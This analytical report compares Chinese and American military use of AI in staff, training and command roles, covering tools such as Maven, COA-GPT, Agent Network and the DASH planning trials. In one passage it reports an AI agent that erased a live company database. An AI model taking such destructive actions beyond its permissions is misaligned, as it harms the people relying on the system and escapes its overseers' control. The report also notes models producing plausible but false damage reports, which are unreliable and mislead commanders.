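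The brigade had used AI to upgrade the simulator behind this drill. The software copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a virtual battlefield as they move, and pits them against an "intelligent Blue force" that can fire simulated munitions. It also analyses the results and shows which team reacted slowly or failed to coordinate. Before the upgrade, assessors had scored such drills partly on their impressions.

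The AI worked as staff for the people running the exercise by analysing performance, and it also played the enemy, apparently taking some of the decisions of an opposing commander. A person gave the brigade its orders throughout. A single training system can therefore use AI as both staff and commander, and the use of AI to command the enemy in a PLA exercise would not be evidence that the PLA wants AI to command its own troops.

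Other branches also train with AI. The PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) describes an air force simulation centre where a fighter pilot who finishes a virtual dogfight gets detailed flight curves and a tactical assessment on screen. Both articles appeared in the military's own newspaper, which has good reason to make the training look impressive. They are good evidence that the tools exist and that troops use them, but not that the troops fight better as a result.

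The public record on combat planning is thinner. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that in August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" for mass air attacks, which helps commanders and pilots prioritize targets and allocate resources. This staff work is consequential because the order of the targets largely determines what gets hit first. However, the unveiling does not show that squadrons have received the system.

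### Who decides, according to the PLA

Chinese military writers have consistently said in public that human commanders should make the final decisions. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) draws on about 57,000 PLA Daily articles about AI, command or party control, selected from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026. It reports that the number of articles explicitly leaving final authority over AI-enabled operations with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

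Lim counted these articles using a program that searched the full text for Chinese phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", alone or near related words. No person or automated classifier sorted the articles one by one, so the counts measure how often the newspaper used certain language, and Lim warns against treating them as a close reading. The counts might include, for example, an article about American policy that mentioned a human in the loop.

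The rise from 45 to 153 also looks smaller beside the growth in AI coverage. Over the same period, articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems went from 967 to 2,513, so the share that asserted human authority grew from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the rise in their number. The newspaper kept repeating its position as its enthusiasm for AI grew, but it did not become much more insistent.

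Lim concludes from this only that the PLA Daily's articles show which position the PLA has repeatedly approved and chosen not to revise. They can't reveal what officers privately think, because the newspaper prints nothing without official authorisation.

The newspaper's writers defend human command mainly on professional grounds. They argue that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war, so only a person can have final authority. This reasoning is close to the U.S. Army's rule on responsibility. Lim found operational arguments of this kind well over 20 times as often as arguments based on party control. He adds that the two overlap in China, where defending a commander's authority can itself be a political act.

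The position still allows a good deal of automation. PLA Daily articles describe humans moving from in the loop to on the loop and finally out of it, with commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the power to intervene. A system that acts unless an officer stops it could fit that description.

Some senior officers want AI to do more. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of a PLA engineering university, wrote in the journal China Military Science in 2026 that algorithms should develop the best plans and AI should automate decision-making in real time. A second article in the journal, by scholars from that university and the National University of Defence Technology, favours joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and form plans. Both summaries come from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which relays a Bloomberg report.

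Whether Zhu's sentence contradicts the PLA Daily depends on what "decision-making" means. It could mean choosing which battery fires at which incoming missile, a task many air-defence systems already automate. It could also mean choosing a course of action, which would make AI a commander. Either way, the article is one general's argument about what the PLA should do. The second article comes closer to the tools Chinese laboratories have described.

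Human authority is of limited use if the commander receives false information. Lim found no article in the newspaper about whether officers who fear Xi's purges might send up false reports that then mislead the military's AI, although it covers both data quality and fabricated data. About 340 articles link AI to the quality of its data, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The term "fabricated data" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

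He expects the damage to depend on how much the software relies on officers' reports. Software that advises a commander on whether a brigade is ready to fight relies on them heavily, while software that finds ships in satellite images has little need of them. The battalion agent would fall in between, since it works from battlefield reports that could come from either soldiers or sensors.

### How close this is to American practice

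| Chinese tool | Role | Grade | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion agent | Staff: ranks unknowns and suggests a response | Prototype | A named unit that uses it |
| Aiwu | Staff, with some control of uncrewed platforms | Published research | Trials with serving officers |
| COA-LLM | Directs a simulated swarm | Published research | Any use outside a simulator |
| Decision-support systems in PLA requests | Mostly staff | Procurement | Delivery and use |
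| Strike planning system | Staff: ranks targets, allocates resources | Prototype at most | A named unit that uses it |
| Rocket Force simulator | Trainer and simulated enemy | Confirmed fielding, by the PLA's account | An independent assessment |

None of these tools has a commander's authority over real Chinese forces. The Chinese and American militaries both want software that combines intelligence, ranks targets and helps to draft plans. Bresnick and colleagues found PLA requests that closely resembled the Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect the headquarters, troops and weapons of all the American services. Both militaries say publicly that a person must remain responsible.

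It is much harder to establish that the two militaries use AI in similar ways. American headquarters are known to use the Maven Smart System in real operations, but no Chinese case is as well documented. The PLA may be behind, or it may only be more secretive and have had no war in which to show its tools. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests watching China's civilian decision-making software as an indirect measure of the military's likely progress. This would show what Chinese engineers can build, but not whether generals trust such software.

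A lack of data may hold back the PLA's military AI. Such systems need data that is not on the internet, such as classified images of equipment and the electronic signatures of radars. Bresnick and colleagues argue that the PLA is short of much of this data because it has little combat experience. Simulations can fill only part of the gap.

American and Chinese projects for AI-assisted decisions differ most clearly in their purposes outside the battlefield. The American projects concentrate on planning and managing forces, while the PLA has also asked for systems that follow foreign news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest. Such a system would only give advice, but that advice would concern what another country is about to do, and it would rely partly on open sources that the other country could fill with false signals.

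## How does the United States use AI as staff and as a training partner?

Jia's team named the U.S. Army's Commander's Virtual Staff as an AI that only assists, and this is a fair example. The Army planned the program because battalion commanders were unhappy with how many computer systems they had to consult, and how much data they had to digest, before making a decision. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Baker, an officer at the laboratory behind it, said in the U.S. Army's *Army applies computer automation to operational decision making* (2015) that the aim was "not to make decisions" but to help commanders make better ones.

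The software was supposed to collect reports from the systems in a command post and compare events, as they happened, with an electronic copy of the plan. When events differed from the plan, it would warn the commander that a decision might be needed. It would also predict what could happen next and list options with the costs and benefits of each. If General Franks had had such a program in 1991, it might have flagged the fifty-five Iraqi tanks as a departure from the plan and offered him scouts or helicopters as options, but he would still have had to choose between them.

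The Army also wanted the software to learn each officer's habits and hoped to save the settings of successful commanders for use in training new commanders.

In later Army projects, officers still made the choice, but software did more of the work leading up to it. One planning program led a staff through each step of the Army's planning process. In the U.S. Army's *Commanders plan; autonomy facilitates*, its project lead compared it to TurboTax, software that helps Americans fill in their tax returns. By 2021 the Army was developing an "Artificial Intelligence Course of Action Recommender". C4ISRNet (2021) reported that soldiers would set the objectives and priorities and the tool would suggest the best action, which is one row further down the scale of delegation than offering a list of options.

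### How COA-GPT turns a map into a plan

COA-GPT, the experimental planner from the Army Research Laboratory, came three years later. Its developers did not train a language model of their own. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe how they used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial model, and put everything it needed to know about warfare into the text they gave it. The process has five steps:

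1. The model receives standing instructions that it is a military commander's assistant. They come with short excerpts from doctrine on kinds of attack and defence, and two types of order it may give. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or it can attack one particular enemy unit.
2. The staff adds the mission and the terrain in ordinary sentences, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its coordinates. One version of the program can also read a satellite image with the forces marked on it.
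3. The model returns a plan with a name, a short explanation of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. The program draws the plan as arrows on a map.
4. An officer types corrections in plain English, and the model revises the plan.
5. Once the officer approves, the program fights the battle in a simulator and adds up the score.

The simulator was a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, in which the game's siege tanks represented Abrams tanks. An American task force of 16 units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy posed little challenge, because most of its units drove to fixed positions near the bridges and fired at whatever came within range.

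Goecks and Waytowich had each version of COA-GPT write five plans and ran each plan ten times. They compared the results with those of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard, and of earlier Army programs that learned by trial and error. Given only text and no human corrections, COA-GPT had a higher average score than any of the earlier programs. Human corrections raised the average and made the results more consistent. The best version still scored 3.4% below the human expert.

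The program received the same two corrections each time. One was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the other specified how to divide the ground forces between a bridge and the enemy artillery. The improvement therefore shows that the program can follow good advice, but not how well an ordinary officer, under pressure and unsure where the enemy is, would correct a plan.

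COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other programs or the human. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle. The score only partly reflects these losses, because losing a unit subtracts just ten points, the same amount that a bridge crossing or a destroyed enemy unit adds. For example, a plan that gets twelve units across, destroys ten enemy units and loses eight of its own scores 120 + 100 − 80 = 140. A plan that gets eight across, destroys eight and loses two also scores 80 + 80 − 20 = 140. Few commanders would consider those results equal, since the first plan loses half the force.

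Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. But COA-GPT introduced the arrangement that most later tools share, in which a general-purpose model drafts a plan, an officer corrects it in plain language, and the software needs no retraining for a new map. The best of the earlier programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the map used in these tests.

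### What Maven puts in front of a commander

The Maven Smart System is the main AI staff tool that American headquarters use in real operations. Its predecessor, Project Maven, began in 2017 with a much narrower job. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, and the Pentagon wanted software to point them to the right moments. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional subcommittee that the software worked but was not enough, because analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens. He was describing a system his own office runs.

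Google was Maven's first contractor, and it let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. The data-analysis company Palantir has since built Maven into a system that covers most of the work between spotting a target and striking it. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews, which draws on Palantir's public demonstrations, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition programs put a yellow box around each possible target and a blue outline around friendly forces and places the military must not strike. Another program proposes which aircraft or other weapon to send.

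Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher leaving a tunnel. Maven marks the launcher on the map and connects it with a radio signal from the same place. It then lists a drone that could arrive in 10 minutes with a small missile, and a jet that could arrive in 25 minutes with a larger bomb. An officer picks one, picks neither, or asks for another look. An intelligence officer, an operations officer and a weapons specialist would once have compiled that list by telephone and slide presentation.

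Users can also ask Maven questions in ordinary language. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported in April that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, provided this feature, and that the Pentagon was looking to replace Claude after a dispute with the company.

The best-known claim about Maven is that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that took a staff of 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. This compares a demonstration with a war, so it probably overstates how much labour the software saves. Even if the true reduction were tenfold rather than a hundredfold, a headquarters could do the same work with 200 people.

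More than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These figures cover all users, not only people who choose targets. Stanley says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps now requires its units to file situation reports through an app inside Maven.

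Maven may also be removing people from one part of staff work, the preparation of intelligence reports. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, said in 2026 that by June the system would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", according to the article on SoylentNews. This was only a plan, and the reports would inform commanders, not make decisions for them. But staff officers normally vouch for the intelligence they pass up. Under this plan no analyst would handle it, so the first person to judge it would be the commander who had to act on it.

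### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, was Maven's largest known test. Stanley said in September that the system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. That fits an independent estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which put the pace after three weeks at between 300 and 500 targets a day, Newsmax reported.

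Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. His statement, which CSET quotes, places Maven in a staff role. The military has not published how many officers shared the approvals, so the four-minute average can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on each target.

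It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. In April, during the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven was performing. By May, Stanley was crediting Maven and a related data platform with enabling the strikes. He told Congress that they had cut targeting from days to seconds and the time to synchronize targeting in the region from weeks to hours. He defined neither figure, but the first may refer to finding a single target and the second to coordinating a list of them. He was also asking Congress to support more spending on AI. Neither he nor Cooper has said how many of Maven's proposals officers rejected or how many turned out to be wrong. Without those figures, the public record supports the claim that AI sped up American targeting, but not the claim that AI improved its quality.

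Other commands used AI for less visible jobs. Technical experts worked beside the staff of U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies around the world, and built prototypes of dozens of apps during the war, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" and explained that the service had, out of necessity, applied machine-learning tools it already had.

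Supply is harder for this software than targeting. Stanley conceded in September that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data back to the factories. CSET studied how AI could help with two other staff jobs, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning daily air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. It found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The PLA, by contrast, lacks combat data.

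### AI agents for offices and for targeting

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, also gives its workforce general-purpose AI through a platform called GenAI.mil. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cites a senior official who said that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million people used AI in their jobs in 2025. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, and a later sponsored article on GovExec (2026) put the number at 1.5 million.

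Since March 2026, GenAI.mil users have been able to build their own AI agents without writing code, MeriTalk reported, and two months later the department had more than 60,000 agents. Some look up passages in federal law, and others answer questions about the law of armed conflict, which is part of a military lawyer's job. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so most of these uses are far from any decision to use force, but they get a very large number of officers used to asking software for advice.

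The tool closest to the battlefield is Agent Network, which the Department of War announced on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and, within seconds, turn what they find into options for a commander. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department emphasises that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The project's partners include the Southern and European commands and the Pacific command, which would fight any war over Taiwan.

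On the scale of delegation, Agent Network proposes options. COA-GPT drafts plans only after an officer gives it a mission, while Agent Network searches constantly and presents whatever it rates as important. The commander still picks the target, but from possibilities the agents have already narrowed down. The project could also grow, because the January 2026 strategy that created it covers agents for battle management "from campaign planning through execution", as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises it. A staff begins to pass on orders during execution.

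Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports doubts about whether such agents are reliable enough. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, however difficult the question, and will make things up if a task needs more. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and is more worried about supervision. He cites a company whose agent erased a database that was in use. A defence official outside the project expected it to be nearly impossible to control all the agents that different Pentagon offices were building.

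The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how well the Pentagon supervises such projects. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. The auditors looked at a selection that included agentic AI and target recognition. They also surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) relays the answers:

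- Six had identified risks in using their system in real operations.
- Four said the requirements for their project did not align with the Pentagon's own guidelines on responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

Ten projects are too few to represent hundreds, and some were at an early stage. Careful teams are also supposed to identify risks. The third answer is more worrying for staff tools, because software that gives good advice during testing can give worse advice once the enemy or the data changes. The office that helps teams follow the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

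The Marine Corps is at an earlier stage with AI agents. It held a four-day workshop at Quantico, Virginia, in March 2026 to inform its policies on them, according to its *Generative & Agentic AI Workshop* (2026). The workshop shows official interest, but not that Marine headquarters rely on agents in operations.

### Testing software against human planners

The best public measurements of AI staff work come from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force held three in Las Vegas in 2025, starting in April. In both the second and third, six companies and one Air Force team brought planning software, and military crews worked on simulated problems.

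| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Draft a course of action involving several services |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality of people's options | Roughly equal to the software's | 48% workable |
| Quality of software's options | Roughly equal to people's, with some unusable | 97% workable, for the best tool |

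For DASH 2, the developers watched human crews work and then had two weeks to build tools for them. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software produced ten options and people produced three, but Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, reported a thirtyfold difference. They may have been counting different tools, because two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem, according to the Department of War.

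Nobody can check 300 plans in the time it takes software to write them. The department reported that in one case a tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. At a 70% rate, 90 plans in a batch of 300 would be invalid. As an example of such a mistake, Claude said the software might choose a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud, which can blind its sensor. He expected that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

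DASH 3 set harder problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and brought in Canadian and British crews. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the striking result that the best software produced workable plans 97% of the time and the people only 48%. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution when he spoke to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

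- The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing just beforehand, including figures for missiles and jammers. People forgot some of it, and the software did not.
- The company with the best tool had reorganised all the data beforehand so that its software could read it.
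- The data was an unclassified substitute for what the crews normally use.
- Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The 97% figure also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% apparently covers the human crews as a group. A fairer comparison would use the average tool or the best crew. DASH 3 also did not fully test whether developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH 2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers added closed airfields and delays by hand.

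Even so, DASH is better evidence than the Chinese battalion agent's test, because the Air Force ran the trials, judged tools from outside companies, and published a measure of plan quality as well as speed. Neither country has shown that these plans would beat an enemy trying to counter them. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for real operations. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

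### When the AI plays the enemy or the boss

American simulators have long used software to play the enemy. The software often follows a simple script, as in the COA-GPT test, where the defenders waited at the crossings. Goecks and Waytowich want future simulators to give the enemy commander intentions and a strategy. Such an enemy would be an AI commander, since it would choose its own course of action. The Pentagon is building a simulation environment called Ender's Foundry, which uses data from live exercises to develop new tactics and improve how people and machines work together.

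In a more unusual exercise, AI played the students' superiors. The Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, ran the exercise during the 2025 school year. Thad Weist, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches there, describes it in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of a division that had to cross a river in a large war. A division takes its orders from a corps, which commands several divisions. The cell meant to play the corps had only one officer, who came from the Army's medical service and had little experience of targeting or intelligence collection.

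The college therefore used a language model as a virtual corps headquarters. The instructors gave it Army doctrine, the corps's original order, and the students' briefing slides, map positions and target lists. Each day the model produced reports on all three divisions in the corps, on where enemy artillery could strike, and on how much damage the students' attacks had done. It also generated complications, including a mass migration that caused unrest behind the division's lines.

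When the instructors decided that a neighbouring division had fallen 12 hours behind, the model identified a gap between the two divisions that the enemy might exploit. It produced two new priority intelligence requirements, the questions about the enemy that a commander most needs answered. The Chinese battalion agent similarly ranks the unknowns in a landing. The model also reassigned aircraft supporting the ground troops and issued updated versions of the commander's intent, the paragraph that U.S. doctrine reserves for the commander.

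An AI therefore acted as the students' superior headquarters. The instructors kept some control, since they set the pace and could introduce events. But the one officer running the corps cell was not an expert in most of what the model wrote and would have struggled to catch a mistake about artillery or intelligence.

Weist was impressed by how much the model produced. Its summaries averaged 20 pages, while those from earlier years had rarely exceeded three. By the third day, after the instructors had fed its earlier summaries back into it, the model was predicting the enemy's movements five days ahead. These predictions are weaker evidence of foresight than they appear, because the model had written much of the story itself and could predict it well without indicating how a real enemy would behave. Weist gives no measure of whether the students learned more than earlier classes had. He also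 warns that a model can produce plausible but false damage reports, that officers may accept its work too readily, and that long documents can be shallow.

The Army has put AI in command in pure simulation too. The laboratory that built COA-GPT also produced the earlier programs it competed against, which controlled every friendly unit throughout the battle with no officer approving their orders. These programs had the same kind of authority over their own side as the Chinese virtual commander, but they ran 16 units in one river crossing, a far smaller task than the joint campaign the Chinese system was designed for.

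The reasons for using AI this way were also similar. Jia's team wanted a virtual commander because the PLA had too few senior officers to play one, and the American college used a language model because it had only one medical officer to play a corps. The college went further in one respect, because its model gave guidance to 61 officers who planned their battle around it, while the Chinese designers wanted simulations that could run without people.

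## Why has each country given AI the role it has?

Neither government has published a full explanation of why it gave AI the role it has. People who built, ordered or regulated the tools have explained some of their choices. Outside analysts have inferred other reasons by looking at which of a military's problems AI might solve. These inferences may be wrong, because a military that has such a problem may still have bought AI for a different purpose.

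| Explanation | What it would explain | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few generals can take part in simulations | The virtual commander | Its designers |
| Chinese officers lack experience | Chinese AI staff | PLA writers admit the weakness; outsiders connect it to AI |
| Xi distrusts his generals | Chinese AI staff | Outsiders |
| The party must control the army | No AI commander over Chinese troops | Press reports, citing a party principle |
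| Only a person can bear responsibility | No AI commander in either country | Both militaries |
| Headquarters have too much data | American AI staff | The U.S. military |
| Junior commanders should use their initiative | AI tools for small American headquarters | Doctrine favours initiative; outsiders connect it to AI |
| Regulations limit autonomy | No American AI commander | The regulations, but only in part |

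The best-documented reason for the role China has given AI is a shortage of generals available for simulations. That shortage explains why the PLA uses AI in simulations, but not why it wants AI in real headquarters or why it has not put AI in command there.

### An army without recent wars

Chinese military writers have complained about their own commanders for years. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) describes the slogans they used. The most serious was the "five incapables", which meant that commanders could not judge a situation, understand orders from above, make clear decisions in time, put together suitable forces, or cope with the unexpected.

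Staff software could help with most of these weaknesses. The battalion agent looks for gaps in a commander's information, which addresses the first, and a program that drafts plans addresses the third and fourth. Helping officers cope with the unexpected is harder, because software trained on past cases or simulations may fail in the same situations that confuse an inexperienced officer.

Xi's reforms have also made the top jobs harder. In 2015 and 2016 he replaced seven military regions, which the ground forces dominated, with five theatre commands that direct ground, naval, air and conventional missile units together. A general who has spent thirty years in the ground forces may now have to decide where to send warships. Wirth expects the PLA to fall short of its goals for joint operations until officers with experience outside their own branch reach senior posts.

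Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) reach a similar judgement in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan and four other countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect the PLA to struggle in a major war with joint operations and "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and striking targets that are not in the plan. They also write that China has improved in almost every area, and that any military, including the American one, would face serious challenges in such a war.

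The weakness is therefore well documented, but its connection with AI is mostly an inference. Inexperience may explain why Chinese leaders hope for so much from AI. But the United States has far more recent combat experience and wants much the same software, so inexperience can't be the only reason to buy it.

### A commission of two

The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022, including Xi, but only four by October 2025. That month the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior generals, the largest single purge of senior officers since China's reform era began, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*.

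On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced investigations of two more members: Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the department that plans operations. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. The only remaining members are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in enforcing discipline and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim also cites an estimate that permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts.

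Lim pointed out in August 2026 that Xi could fill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that the Central Committee met in October and promoted Zhang to the Politburo, the party's top governing body. But the meeting's closing statement announced no appointments to the commission's five empty seats, according to *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026), from Paraguay's ABC Color.

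Lim suggests two explanations for the vacancies. Xi may accept a less capable military to secure its loyalty, or he may regard the commission as largely ceremonial because he now commands through his personal staff. Xi may also be waiting for the party congress in the second half of 2027, which is due to renew the party's leading bodies.

### Would Xi rely on machines instead?

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who studied the PLA's requests to companies, argued in Foreign Affairs that China's leaders do not fully trust the military's chain of command. These leaders may therefore look to decision-support systems to make up for what the three call a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim calls this the substitution thesis.

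The idea is plausible because a purge removes experienced officers. Jones and colleagues are unsure whether the PLA is choosing their replacements for fighting ability or loyalty. If a new general is loyal but inexperienced, software could give him the options an experienced staff would have offered. Beijing could also use the software to check his proposals.

However, the purges can't have started the PLA's work on AI, and at most they strengthened an existing motive for it. The PLA was exploring AI for wargames by 2019, and the virtual commander became public in May 2024, before most of the commission's members were purged.

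The PLA Daily also gives the thesis almost no support. Its many articles on human authority suggest a role for AI in assisting commanders, but don't present it as a remedy for bad ones. Lim concludes that if Xi is using AI to replace his officers' judgement, he is contradicting the military's stated position. Lim admits that this doesn't prove the policy will fail. The newspaper could hardly report that the leadership distrusts its generals, so the absence of such reports is weak evidence about Xi's motives.

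Even if the thesis is right, it predicts only that Chinese headquarters will use more AI in staff roles. Bresnick and colleagues are writing about software that supports decisions, and a general who replaces advisers with software is still in command.

### When officers send false reports

Lim's main practical objection is that software meant to make up for weak officers would depend on what those officers report. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report that everything is going well.

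Suppose ten brigades have 100 vehicles each, and a landing needs 800 in working order. Each brigade reports 90 ready when it has 60. The software counts 900 and rates the plan feasible, but only 600 vehicles can move. An experienced chief of staff might know which brigades exaggerate and telephone them, whereas the software would need another source to detect the error.

Exercises should reveal the shortage of working vehicles, because broken ones can't take part. But if officers also falsify the exercise results, the software learns from records that falsely confirm that all 90 reported vehicles worked. More of this data would make its estimates more confident but no more accurate.

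The PLA's leaders know that false reporting happens. Lim reports that new PLA disciplinary rules from late 2025 forbid officers to fake their readiness for war or invent training results. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records among the ways corruption might weaken the PLA in war.

Lim offers two possible reasons why the PLA Daily never connects the purges, false reports and AI. Officers may see the danger but be unable to write about it, or they may not have noticed it. Researchers can't tell from open sources which is true. In either case, the military can't discuss a remedy in its own newspaper.

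AI might also reduce the problem. For example, the Rocket Force brigade's simulator records results that assessors used to judge partly by impression. Satellites and vehicle sensors could provide other checks. But officers can rehearse a drill until the recorded results look good, and a commander who expects punishment for bad numbers has a strong incentive to do so.

### The Party commands the gun

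Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the party. Wirth writes that the PLA still belongs to the party, not the Chinese state, and that its primary task is still to secure the party's rule. Political commissars and party committees oversee personnel and political training in even the smallest units. A commissar works alongside the military commander, which Jones and colleagues think could cause confusion and slow decisions in wartime.

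The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows why the party wants this control. The bombing was an accident according to Wirth, although Kania (2025) notes in *Command Confrontation* that Beijing at first believed it was deliberate. Some Chinese generals demanded retaliation, but Jiang Zemin, who then led the party, was strong enough to refuse. An AI commander with authority over real missiles could have made the decision on retaliation before any party leader heard of it.

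The party can also promote, dismiss or imprison a general, but it cannot control a program in these ways. Control over an AI commander would depend on whoever wrote its instructions and chose its training data, so the party would have to worry about disloyal engineers as well as disloyal generals. This is a good reason to expect China to reject an independent AI commander, and it is consistent with Chen's report that the principle of party command rules one out.

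But the same principle might make a fully obedient AI commander attractive. Xi has concentrated military decisions in his own hands, and a program that carried out his instructions exactly could look safer than a general with a following of his own. There is no public evidence that Chinese leaders think this way.

The PLA Daily seldom cites party control as a reason to limit AI's role in command, so outsiders who call it the main obstacle are relying more on how the Chinese system works than on what the military has written about AI.

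### American staffs and the commander's responsibility

American officials have been more open about why they wanted AI staff. The Army planned the Commander's Virtual Staff, and the Pentagon started Project Maven, because people had more data than they had the time and attention to handle. The United States has many experienced commanders, so it had less need for AI that imitates one.

Another reason is that large headquarters have become easy targets. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the laboratory that built COA-GPT, said in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* that an American-style command post, with its tents, vehicles and antennas, "survives minutes" on the front in Ukraine. Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, suggested that AI could let a small forward post plan complicated operations without a large staff.

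The main obstacle to an AI commander in the US documents is accountability. Under the Army's rule, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. The reasons above for wanting AI staff don't explain this limit, because a busy headquarters would save even more time if software made the decisions too.

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set a new policy on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who pass down authority, direction and control. Under this definition, software could help those individuals but could not be one of them. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable as AI improves, although that passage mainly concerns civil liberties and privacy.

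Mission command is a weaker explanation. A superior states the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it, as Colonel Holder did when he sent his scouts forward without waiting for General Franks. This gives Americans a reason to give junior commanders good staff tools. But accountability, not mission command, again explains why AI may not command, because an army used to delegating might just as easily delegate to software.

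Like American doctrine, Chinese military doctrine prescribes mission command, Wirth writes, but Xi's centralisation and demands for discipline work against it. Officers at every level pass responsibility upward. The two militaries therefore differ more in practice than in doctrine.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

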